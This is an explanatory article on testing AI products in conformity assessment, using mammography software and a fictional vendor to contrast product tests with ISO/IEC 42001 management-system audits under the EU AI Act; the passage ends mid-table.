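# Product testing of AI systems in conformity assessment

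## What does it mean to test an AI system as a product?

Conformity assessment shows whether something meets stated requirements. Laboratories have long done this for kettles, lifts and X-ray machines. For an AI system, product testing is the part of conformity assessment in which a tester measures what one version of a particular system does. This differs from an audit of the company behind the system, which examines how the company works. People easily confuse the two because both can end in a certificate.

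Software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) is a good example, because companies already sell it and researchers have measured it many times. The software gives each examination a score, and a score past a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports a test of one such program on mammograms of women who had already had cancer in one breast. The test included 454 examinations with a new cancer in the other breast and 454 without one. With the threshold fixed in advance at 10, the program flagged 271 of the cancers and raised 28 false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 59.7%, and its specificity, the share of cancer-free examinations it did not flag, was 93.8%.

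A laboratory could test where a breast-screening program marks a cancer as well as which breast it flags, because a program can flag the right breast and mark the wrong spot in it. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) scored a commercial algorithm both by breast and by individual lesion, on 1,200 mammograms that 1,258 trained people had also read. Human readers are an obvious standard of comparison. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 cases from five screening services, where the AI system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54, but the AI system also recalled more women, 6.5% against 5.5%.

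None of these figures shows how fast the software runs or how much computing power it needs. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), testing in machine learning mostly stops at model performance and leaves out throughput, resource consumption and robustness, and models then fail when developers try to integrate them into a working system. A model is only a component, so testing it alone misses many properties of the whole system.

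The tester first has to specify exactly which product is being tested. The program in *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* is MammoScreen version 2.2. Its makers trained that version on more than 300,000 mammograms from five makes of scanner. It takes the four images of a standard examination and returns the positions of suspicious findings, each with a score from 1 to 10. A version trained on different data would be a different product for the purposes of a test, even under the same name. The same version with a different alarm threshold would arguably be a different product too, since moving the threshold trades missed cancers against false alarms.

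### From a measurement to an assessment

A sensitivity of 59.7% can count as a pass or a fail only once somebody has stated what the software should achieve. The standard vocabulary for this comes from ISO/IEC 17000, an international text that the Slovenian standards institute has adopted unchanged (SIST, 2020). It defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", for instance in a law or a technical standard. The object of conformity assessment is whatever the requirement applies to, such as a product, a process, a person, an organisation or, importantly for AI, a set of data. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that the object fulfils the requirement, although it may also show that the object does not.

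Requirements may be detailed or general. "Accurate enough for screening" is a general one, and a laboratory can do little with it until someone turns it into a number. The five-service study set a margin of 5%, the most by which the AI system's results could fall short of the human readers'. The system's specificity was within that margin, and its sensitivity was higher than the readers'. These measurements cannot show whether 5% was the right margin.

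Measuring is also only one step in conformity assessment. The first steps are to select the material, here the mammograms, and to determine the facts, by testing or otherwise. A research paper usually ends there, but conformity assessment continues with a review of whether the material and results are good enough to support a conclusion. Someone then decides whether the object has met the requirement. If it has, a formal statement is issued to say so, a step ISO/IEC 17000 calls attestation. Surveillance afterwards checks that the statement still holds.

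In conformity assessment, the name of each activity has its own meaning, though the names sound nearly interchangeable in everyday English. Each activity also has a separate standard for the bodies that carry it out.

- Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure, such as running the software on 908 examinations and counting. Laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, which IEC (2017) summarises as requirements for competence, impartiality and consistent operation.
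- Inspection is an examination that ends in a finding on conformity, and where the requirement is only general, the inspector's professional judgement has to fill the gap. An expert who looks at the program's screens and judges whether a doctor could misread them is inspecting. Inspection bodies follow ISO/IEC 17020, of which ISO (2026) published a third edition in March 2026.
- An audit collects information and weighs it against requirements fixed beforehand. A product can be its object, but the word goes most often with management systems, such as those that companies build to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1.
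- Certification is an independent body's statement that the object fulfils the requirements. Bodies that certify products follow ISO/IEC 17065. A revision is close: DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took comments on the final draft until 28 October 2026.
- Accreditation is a statement about the assessors. An accreditation body, which has to meet ISO/IEC 17011, confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent for its work.

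*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (CEN/CLC/TR 17894), divides conformity assessment for AI into five levels, from accreditation bodies at level 1 to the AI system and its requirements at level 5. It names ISO/IEC 17065, the product-certification standard, as the preferred standard for independent assessment of high-risk AI systems. Certifiers who follow that standard may draw on laboratory tests or inspections, so the word "certified" alone doesn't show how much testing took place. Readers can find that in the certification scheme, the rulebook that sets out what is assessed, against which requirements and by which methods.

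It also matters who does the assessing. If the maker of the mammography software tests it, that is a first-party activity, even if the maker hires an outside consultant and controls the work. A hospital that tries the software before buying is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC 17000 also lists regulators who act for consumers as an example of second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A maker's own formal statement of conformity is a declaration, and only a third party's counts as certification. A first-party measurement can still be accurate, and the maker may well have the best equipment and the most data, but outsiders have less reason to take its word.

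### Training, validation and test data

Most programs of this kind come out of supervised learning, which Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, describe in some detail. Developers start from examples with known answers: mammograms, each with the label "cancer" or "no cancer". They choose a type of model with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and an algorithm changes these little by little until the model's outputs fit the labels well. Doing well on those examples is only a means, though. The developers want generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that the model has yet to meet. In symbols, they want a model *f* with a low risk *R*:

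R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct answer, and *L* is the penalty for answering *f(x)* when the correct answer is *y*. The term *p(x)* is how often each input occurs, and *p(y | x)* is how likely each answer is, given the input. The risk is the average penalty over every case the model will receive, with common cases counting for more. Nobody has all those cases, so a tester cannot calculate the risk and can only estimate it, by averaging the penalty over a sample.

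The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the sample matches *p*. If each wrong answer in the study of breast cancer survivors counts as a penalty of 1, the estimate is the error rate, which was 23% (211 errors in 908 examinations). But the study was designed so that half of the examinations contained a cancer. Where one woman in a hundred has cancer, the same program with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an error rate of about 7%, but only about one in eleven of its alarms would be correct, compared with nine in ten in the study.

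Developers divide their data into three sets so that they can estimate a model's performance fairly. They fit the parameters to the training data, and use the validation data to compare versions, adjust settings and decide when to stop training. They use the test data to estimate the finished model's performance, which works only if those data have not been used earlier. The Japanese study *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)* follows this pattern. It built its final model with the training and validation sets, and after 300 passes accuracy had risen on both. If accuracy had risen only on the training set, the model would probably have been memorising. The study used the test set only after this, and the model reached a sensitivity of 83.5% and a specificity of 84.7% on it.

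Reporting the score on the validation data would have taken less work, but it would tend to overstate the model's performance. Developers keep the version that does best on those particular cases, and some of its lead over the other versions is usually luck.

"Validation" means different things in machine learning and in conformity assessment. In machine learning it is a stage of development, before the model is finished. In ISO/IEC 17000 it is confirmation, based on objective evidence, that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met, and it normally comes at the end. (The related term in that standard, "verification", concerns claims about things that have already happened.) Both senses can appear in the same paper. The Japanese study used a "validation dataset" to build its model and, a paragraph later, "validated" the model's accuracy on the test dataset. A provider who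 reports having validated a system may therefore mean that an assessor has strong evidence to examine, or only that someone tuned the model properly. From here on, "validation data" always has the machine-learning sense.

### Why a learned model is an odd thing to test

With conventional software, a programmer writes down the rules and a tester can read them. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with learned models, whose decision patterns emerge from data. The mammography program's code mostly describes how to multiply and add, while what distinguishes a tumour from a harmless shadow is spread across the parameters. A tester therefore learns little from reading the code and also needs to examine the data.

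An AI system also has no full specification to test against. A calculator has one, since arithmetic fixes the right answer to every sum. For a system that detects cancer in scans, nobody can write down which arrangements of grey pixels are cancer, and if somebody could, there would be little need to train a model. People can instead specify a rate, such as a minimum share of cancers found in a given population, so a single missed tumour does not show that the product has failed its requirement.

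The biggest difficulty is that correct behaviour on some inputs does not prove correct behaviour on others. Testing every input is not feasible, since even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about 10^30 possible forms. The problem predates machine learning. According to TR 17894, European assessors of medical devices used to insist on examining a software maker's whole quality system, because they held that exhaustive testing of software is impossible and product checks alone give too little assurance. This reasoning is a strong argument against relying only on product tests, but a weaker one against testing itself, because a sample can support a sound estimate without covering every case.

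The sample cannot show how the system will perform on cases of a different kind. As Schweighofer and colleagues spell out, the usual estimate assumes that test cases and future cases come independently from the same unchanging source. Mammography shows how easily this assumption can fail. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports considerable differences in one commercial algorithm's performance on 22,673 examinations from three types of device in a Swiss screening programme. The data included only 130 cancers, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain. In the five-service study, however, performance held up at every service. Variation is therefore not inevitable, but a tester has to check for it. MammoScreen 2.2 was trained on images from five makes of scanner, but the evaluation mentioned earlier used images from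 only one, so it did not test the system on the other four.

An average can also hide weak spots within a single test set. In the Japanese study, the overall AUC was 0.841. (The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random cancer case a higher score than a random cancer-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The study also broke down the results by breast density, type of finding, scanner maker and other factors, and described the accuracy as "almost consistent", although the subgroup AUCs ranged from 0.639 to 0.906. That description seems generous, and a hospital whose patients mostly fell into the weakest group would have reason to disagree with it.

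### The EU AI Act as a product-safety law

The EU's AI Act applies this way of thinking to AI by law. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) recounts that lawmakers first conceived the Act as product-safety legislation, and that conformity assessment came from earlier laws of that kind, such as those on machinery and diagnostic devices. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A high-risk system is one that the Act subjects to detailed requirements because of its use or the product it belongs to; the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated to carry out assessments required by law, though not every high-risk system needs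 to be assessed by one. A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It lists only one harmonised standard as published, which covers the provider's quality management system, so laboratories still have no harmonised standard that sets requirements for the product itself.

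## How does a product test differ from an audit of a management system?

A company could follow every clause of the European quality management standard and still sell software that misses too many cancers. The table compares a product test with an audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

| | Management-system audit | Product test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The policies, roles and procedures of an organisation or one of its departments | One version of one AI system, with its settings |
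| Evidence | Documents, records, interviews and observation of work | Outputs on cases with known answers |
| What the assessor samples | Staff, projects and records | Cases from the population that the system will serve |
| Who sets the threshold | The standard sets requirements for the procedures; the organisation sets the limits that its own models must meet | A law, standard, certification scheme or buyer, before the test; in a first-party test, often the provider |
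| Content of the certificate or report | The management system meets the standard, within a stated scope | The measured values for the tested version and, where someone has set a requirement, whether they meet it |
| When it lapses | After three years, or sooner if surveillance turns up serious problems | On no fixed date, but it stops describing the product once the product changes |

### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, step by step

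ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI. Suppose a fictional company, Tarnwick Imaging, sells breast-screening software and wants a certificate. It must first decide what the certificate should cover, which need not be the whole company. A single department can count as the organisation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group. A new company may even qualify before it is fully operational if it can show that its procedures and governance are in place, so it could be certified before it has much of a product to test.

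Tarnwick also draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls, or specific measures, that it applies and gives reasons for leaving others out. An annex to the standard supplies a set of controls. One of these, on testing, requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and by what criteria. The standard lets the organisation choose the criteria.

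The audit has two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents. They check that the required documents exist, that the scope makes sense and that Tarnwick has started internal audits of its system. From this they judge whether the company is ready for stage 2 and what to focus on in that stage.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. They might pick the latest release of the screening software and ask for its test plan, its results, the minutes of the release meeting and the name of whoever approved it. They might then interview the engineer who ran the test, to see whether the engineer's account matches the records. They can't read everything, so they choose a sample of projects, staff and records. Where practice departs from a requirement,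 they record a nonconformity. Tarnwick has to correct the major nonconformities before it can get its certificate, and needs an acceptable plan for the minor ones. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate is normally valid for three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system, and do a fuller audit before the certificate is renewed.

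ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds rules for certifiers. An auditor needs a university-level education or the equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year related to AI, 24 hours of audit training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and the client's sector. Lead auditors are supposed to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 they may count information-security audits instead, presumably because few people had done three AI audits when the standard came out. These qualifications are sensible for judging an organisation, but none of them requires an auditor to have measured a model's performance.

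Other rules protect the audit's independence and depth. The certifier may not advise the client on managing AI, carry out the client's internal audits or outsource the certification audit. It must ask beforehand whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't audit properly without that material, the audit must wait until they get access.

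ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certifier must have insurance for damage that follows from breaches of organisational obligations, and a note distinguishes this from product liability.

### A product test, from requirement to report

If Tarnwick wants a laboratory to test its software, the laboratory first records the version, the alarm threshold, the scanners the software accepts and what doctors will use it for. It also needs a numerical requirement. Suppose the buyer, a group of hospitals, wants a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 90% among the women it screens.

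The laboratory next writes a test plan, which covers where the cases will come from, how many it needs and how it will establish the correct answer for each. It might use a biopsy to confirm a cancer, and two years without a diagnosis to confirm that a woman was healthy. The plan also has to cover problem cases, such as images that the software rejects, because leaving them out could make the product look better than it is. The laboratory should settle all this before it sees any outputs, because afterwards it could too easily choose rules that favour the product.

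Now it collects an independent test sample of cases from the hospitals' population that were not used to develop the software. It runs the software, compares each output with the correct answer, and calculates the sensitivity and specificity along with their uncertainty. A statistical rule, also fixed beforehand, determines how much allowance to make for chance. The test report identifies the software, the method, the date and the results. Under ISO/IEC 17025, it must also include a statement that the results relate only to the items tested, so they won't cover Tarnwick's next version.

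*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes how researchers rebuilt and improved a program that sorts facial expressions into four emotions, for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's mood. The improved program reached 68.2% accuracy, above the required minimum of 60%, but only 45.6% on people aged 70 or over. The researchers passed it because they couldn't find more training images of old people, who were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that other uses would require a fix before certification, so the same results could fail the program for use in a care home. This was a first-party assessment, in which the people who improved the program judged whether it was good enough.

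### One company, four outcomes

Tarnwick's procedures can be good or bad, and its model can pass or fail the hospitals' test. Suppose first that the procedures are good and the model passes. Tarnwick documents its data, keeps its testers apart from its developers and tests every release. The auditors find nothing serious, and the laboratory measures a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 93%. The hospitals then have good evidence about this version and some reason to expect that Tarnwick will take care with the next one.

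Suppose instead that nobody at Tarnwick writes test plans or can say which images went into training. The auditors refuse to issue a certificate. The model could still score 81% in the laboratory, since a talented team with good images can build a good model without writing anything down. A hospital that needs only this version might reasonably buy it. But Tarnwick may be unable to make the next update as good, or to notice if it is worse.

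If the same careless company produced a model that found only 60% of cancers, the model would fail the product test and the company would fail the audit. The audit would still be useful because it would identify one place to look for the cause, the missing records of the training data.

The most worrying combination is good procedures with a failing model, because the company earns a genuine certificate even though its product isn't good enough. Suppose Tarnwick's test plan sets a minimum sensitivity of 70%. Its engineers test the software on 300 cancers from three hospitals, all with new scanners, and measure 78%. A colleague reviews the result and the head of quality signs it. Tarnwick's procedure requires a plan, a limit, a review and a signature, and the auditors find all four in the records, so they have no nonconformity to report. The laboratory then runs the software on 400 cancers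 from the hospital group, where many of the scanners are older. The software finds 264, or 66%, and misses 136. The hospitals' requirement allowed it to miss no more than 100.

Nobody lied or broke a rule. Tarnwick chose its own limit, which was lower than the hospitals needed, and its own test cases, which were unlike the hospitals' patients. An auditor who knew about screening might well ask about the scanners, and might record a nonconformity if Tarnwick's own procedures called for representative data. But the auditor could only suspect that sensitivity would drop on older machines. Somebody would have to run the software to find out by how much.

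Accurate records can also omit an important measurement. In the emotion-recognition study, the documentation of the original program consisted mainly of accuracy figures, and the researchers' reconstruction got about 54% of faces right. Further testing showed that the reconstruction's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. With four emotions to choose from, a program with no preference would give each one 25%. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* treats this as a serious reliability problem that the accuracy figures had hidden. That may be a little strong, because the answers were right as often as before and the low confidence could partly come from the way the researchers trained the reconstruction, with a penalty that ignores the size of the scores. But a user who relied on those scores to decide when a person should step in would have found no warning in the documents.

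### The European quality management standard

CEN and CENELEC developed the European quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, which was numbered prEN 18286 as a draft. It was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Its reference has since been published in the Official Journal through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The standard was late, as CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines for the high-risk standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

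CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when Europe wrote EN 18286, but the AIQI Consortium explains that ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with an organisation's practices, whereas the Act deals with particular AI systems and their safety.

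CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that went out for comment in October 2025, reflects this difference throughout. It adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001 but uses "quality" to mean compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations a lot of freedom to set their own objectives and also covers those that only use other people's AI, whereas EN 18286 is for providers. EVS's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the final version, lists the main audience as organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

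Under the draft, a provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to each system and turn them into features it can verify. It must also be able to link each version on the market to that version's documentation and evidence. Each system has its own technical documentation. The description of the quality management system is common to all the provider's systems, so an auditor who read only that description would learn how the provider works but very little about any one product.

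The draft also deals with testing more than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It requires test plans that suit the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, procedures that others can reproduce, and numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. However, the provider sets the limits, and the draft contains no minimum sensitivity for cancer software or minimum accuracy for anything else. Tarnwick could probably satisfy the clause with its 70% if it could explain how it got from the legal requirements to that figure.

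The standard's legal effect is also narrow. An annex to the CEN-CENELEC draft lists the parts of the Act to which a provider is presumed to conform if it complies with the standard. Most are in Article 17, and the others are the duties to draw up technical documentation and to monitor systems after sale. The list does not include Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, for which CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards. A provider that follows EN 18286 must still show by other means that its system is accurate enough. Where Annex VII of the Act applies, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the system's technical documentation as separate tasks.

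### The case for auditing processes

Process audits still have advantages. A product test covers one version, and a software company may release several in a year, but a procedure for testing releases applies to every release until the company changes it. The same procedure can serve both a breast-screening program and a chest X-ray program, so Tarnwick could spread the cost of one audit over both. Each product test would need its own cases and correct answers, and establishing those answers for cancer requires biopsies and years of follow-up.

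LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing, chose to certify processes even though it also tests products and had evaluated more than 950 AI systems by 2023. *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023), a presentation by the head of LNE's AI evaluation department, lists three obstacles to certifying products: the peculiarities of each sector, the cost of testing and the test methods. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* avoids them by covering how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains machine learning, in any sector. It sets no requirements for the AI functions themselves, since those would depend on the use, and Delaborde describes it as "not meant to certify the AI product itself".

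LNE's process certification for AI follows a sequence close to that of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. According to its brochure for applicants, *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the process begins with a study of the company's documents and an initial audit. A committee then reviews the file before LNE decides on certification. Follow-up audits come after 12 and 24 months and a renewal audit after three years. Companies can combine this certificate with one for ISO/IEC 42001, which LNE also offers (*ISO 42001 certification*).

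LNE's auditors go into technical detail. According to Delaborde, they check how the company controls the representativeness of its data, the quality of its labels and the independence of its test set. They also look for separate development and evaluation roles, repeatable measurements and tests in real operating conditions. The company has to agree its acceptance criteria with the customer. That would have helped in the Tarnwick case, because the hospitals could have rejected the 70% limit before anyone ran a test.

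But a good process is only indirect evidence about a product. An audit gives a buyer reason to think that the company would have caught a bad model, but only if the company's tests can catch one. Audits are also cheap per system partly because nobody independent measures most of the systems. And an audit can show that Tarnwick will probably test its next version, but not that the version will pass.

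Even certified companies can blur the distinction. In testimonials that LNE publishes, a manager at the road builder Colas talks about certifying the company's "solution", a product called Infracare. Two managers at the bank Crédit Agricole talk about their certified project method, which is a more accurate description of what LNE certifies. Testimonials can't show how good the indirect evidence is. That would require testing a sample of products from certified companies and counting the failures, ideally alongside a sample from companies without the certificate.

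### Schemes that combine both

A certification scheme can combine audits and tests. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier working to ISO/IEC 17065 to take an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating work. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 17067, the standard on designing product certification schemes, sets out several types of scheme, which differ mainly in what the certifier keeps checking after the initial assessment.

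- Type 1a rests on tests of one or more samples of the product, and type 1b on tests from a whole batch. There is no surveillance afterwards.
- In type 2, the certifier later takes samples from the open market and tests them.
- In type 3, the later samples come from the factory, and the certifier also assesses the production process.
- Type 4 allows samples from the factory, the market or both, again with an assessment of production.
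- Type 5 adds audits of the management system to these checks.
- Type 6 is for services and processes.

These scheme types suit kettles better than software. A certifier would learn nothing by testing extra copies of one software version from the developer, because they are all identical, whereas two kettles from the same production line can differ. But the version, the settings and the customer's equipment do change, so a sensible equivalent of market surveillance would be to test the systems running in a few hospitals. For Tarnwick, a type 1a scheme with the hospitals' requirement would have exposed the failing model, and a type 5 scheme could have exposed the bad procedures as well.

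TÜV AUSTRIA combines the two approaches in a scheme called Trusted AI. It starts with a catalogue of requirements and then carries out an audit based on documents and interviews. Assessors then carry out a technical inspection of the machine-learning artefacts, such as the model, and the protection against manipulation. If the requirements are met, TÜV AUSTRIA issues a certificate, carries out a monitoring audit every year and recertifies after three years. The catalogue has 21 categories for security, 12 for functional requirements such as data and model selection, 9 for ethics and 14 for data protection, so most of it concerns matters other than model performance.

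The scheme currently covers only supervised learning. TÜV AUSTRIA started there because the problems are clearly defined and the models allow formal validation. The certificate confirms that an application is robust, safe and suitable for defined uses. It is therefore a statement about a product, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't be. The scheme looks closest to type 5 in ISO/IEC 17067, but its yearly step is an audit, and the published sequence doesn't repeat the technical inspection each year. If Tarnwick retrained its model in the second year, the content of the monitoring audit would determine whether anyone independent measured the new version before the certificate was due for renewal.

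## What does European law require to be tested, and by whom?

The hospitals in the Tarnwick example could require a sensitivity of 75% because they were the buyers. The EU AI Act sets no required sensitivity for breast-screening software. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it lets providers set nearly all the numerical requirements and, for most uses, assess their own systems.

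The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of the AI Act's article on conformity assessment and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Summaries give different adoption dates, perhaps because several steps could count as adoption. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the text on 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act.

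### What providers have to measure

Articles 9, 10 and 15 contain most of the requirements a laboratory could measure. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, and during development where appropriate. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. They must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose, so a provider can't choose the pass mark after running the test.

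Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of that use. The provider must look for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and act on what it finds. If a system was built without training on data, for instance from hand-written rules, these requirements apply only to the test data.

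Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means that the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. Cybersecurity includes resistance to attackers who corrupt the training data, tamper with pre-trained components or craft inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

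None of the three articles contains a minimum value. The few numbers elsewhere in the requirements have little to do with performance. For example, two qualified people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, and providers must keep a system's logs for at least six months. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not have to set minimum levels.

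It is reasonable that the Act sets no error rate, because it covers both CV sorters and cancer detectors, and no single rate would make sense for both. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation. Tarnwick could argue that 70% is appropriate, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue from medical practice rather than from the text of the Act.

### Internal control

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. For every area except biometrics, Article 43 requires internal control under Annex VI, which does not involve a notified body.

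Under Annex VI, a company that sells CV-sorting software carries out the whole assessment itself, which is called first-party assessment. It checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the software meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the software in an EU database.

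Article 9 requires the testing, and Annex VI adds no test of its own. The company puts the results in its technical documentation, so the conformity assessment is mostly a review of its own file. It doesn't have to show that file to anyone outside unless an authority asks for it. The company may hire a laboratory but isn't required to.

### Biometrics, where the standards decide

The biometric category consists of remote identification, systems that sort people into categories, and emotion recognition. Providers of these systems may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body under Annex VII. The Commission can adopt common specifications as a stopgap when standards are late, and applying those would also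 give the provider this choice.

This choice is not yet available in practice. CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards for accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), data quality (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283), but none of them is on the European Parliament's October 2026 list of published harmonised standards, and EN 18286 can't replace them. If the standards were still missing once the rules apply, anyone who wanted to sell the emotion-recognition program for the art installation would probably need a notified body to assess it, as the researchers' own assessment would no longer be enough.

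A market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place when a biometric system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. Market surveillance authorities are the public bodies that check products already on sale.

### The two strands of Annex VII

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page reproduces the procedure for assessment by a notified body. The procedure has two parts, one for the provider's quality management system and one for the technical documentation of each AI system. Suppose the makers of the emotion program go through both.

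For the quality management strand, the provider sends the notified body a list of all the AI systems that its quality management system covers, the technical documentation for each, and a description of its procedures. It also declares in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives reasons. The provider then has to keep the procedures working and report any intended changes to them. The notified body returns for periodic audits and may enter the premises where people design and test the systems. These audits resemble those for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, except that the notified body has an explicit power to run additional tests during them on systems it has already certified.

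The provider must apply separately for the assessment of the technical documentation, and may choose the notified body. The assessors examine that documentation for the emotion program. They can access the training, validation and test data if they need it, and the trained model as a last resort.

Point 4.4 introduces testing. If the file isn't enough for a proper assessment, the notified body may ask the provider for further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests still don't satisfy it, the notified body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". For example, the emotion program did much worse on people aged 70 or over than on others, and an assessor who saw this could ask for a larger test on that age group. If the provider tested thirty more faces and the assessor thought that was too few, the assessor would have to find more faces and run the program on them.

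This duty arises only when the notified body is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, and Annex VII has no criteria for when it should be. A notified body that finds the tests convincing can issue a certificate without running the system. That may be reasonable if the provider tested well, but the certificate doesn't prove that anyone independent tested the product.

Providers also choose and pay their assessors, so an assessor known to be strict might lose business. To limit this risk, the Act requires notified bodies to tell each other which certificates they have refused, so that a rejected provider can't hide the refusal from the next body it tries. National authorities can also withdraw the designation of a body that does its job badly. Whether these protections are enough will depend on how often authorities check the bodies' work.

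It is also unclear who may run the tests. Article 33 lets notified bodies subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees, the subcontractor meets the same requirements and the notified body takes full responsibility. A notified body without its own collection of face images or mammograms might want to use a specialist laboratory. But the words "itself directly" in point 4.4 could mean that it may not subcontract these tests. Allowing subcontracting seems more practical, since few notified bodies will have suitable data for every kind of system, but the wording gives little support for it.

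If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. The certificate names the provider, identifies the AI system, gives the conclusions of the examination and lists any conditions for its validity. The certificate and its annexes must also contain the information others need to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control it in use. Annex VII doesn't expressly require measured values on the certificate, but buyers can find the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, where Article 15 requires it.

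If the system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. If the fault is in the training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

Even after the system passes its assessment, the provider remains responsible for meeting the requirements, a responsibility it takes on by signing the declaration of conformity. The notified body's number appears after the CE marking, so a buyer can at least see whether a notified body took part.

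### AI in products that already have their own law

Tarnwick's software belongs to neither group, because it is a medical device. EU law already required a conformity assessment for medical devices, toys, lifts and various other products before the AI Act. (Machinery left this group in 2026.) Under Article 43(3), the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. This also applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III.

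Only some of Annex VII applies on this route. The original Act applied points 4.3 to 4.5 and one paragraph of point 4.6, and the 2026 amendment added the assessment and surveillance of the quality management system.

| Part of Annex VII | What it covers | Does it apply to AI in regulated products? |
|---|---|---|
| Point 3 | Assessment of the quality management system | Yes, since the 2026 amendment |
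| Points 4.1 and 4.2 | Application for an assessment of the technical documentation | No |
| Point 4.3 | Examination of the documentation, with access to data | Yes |
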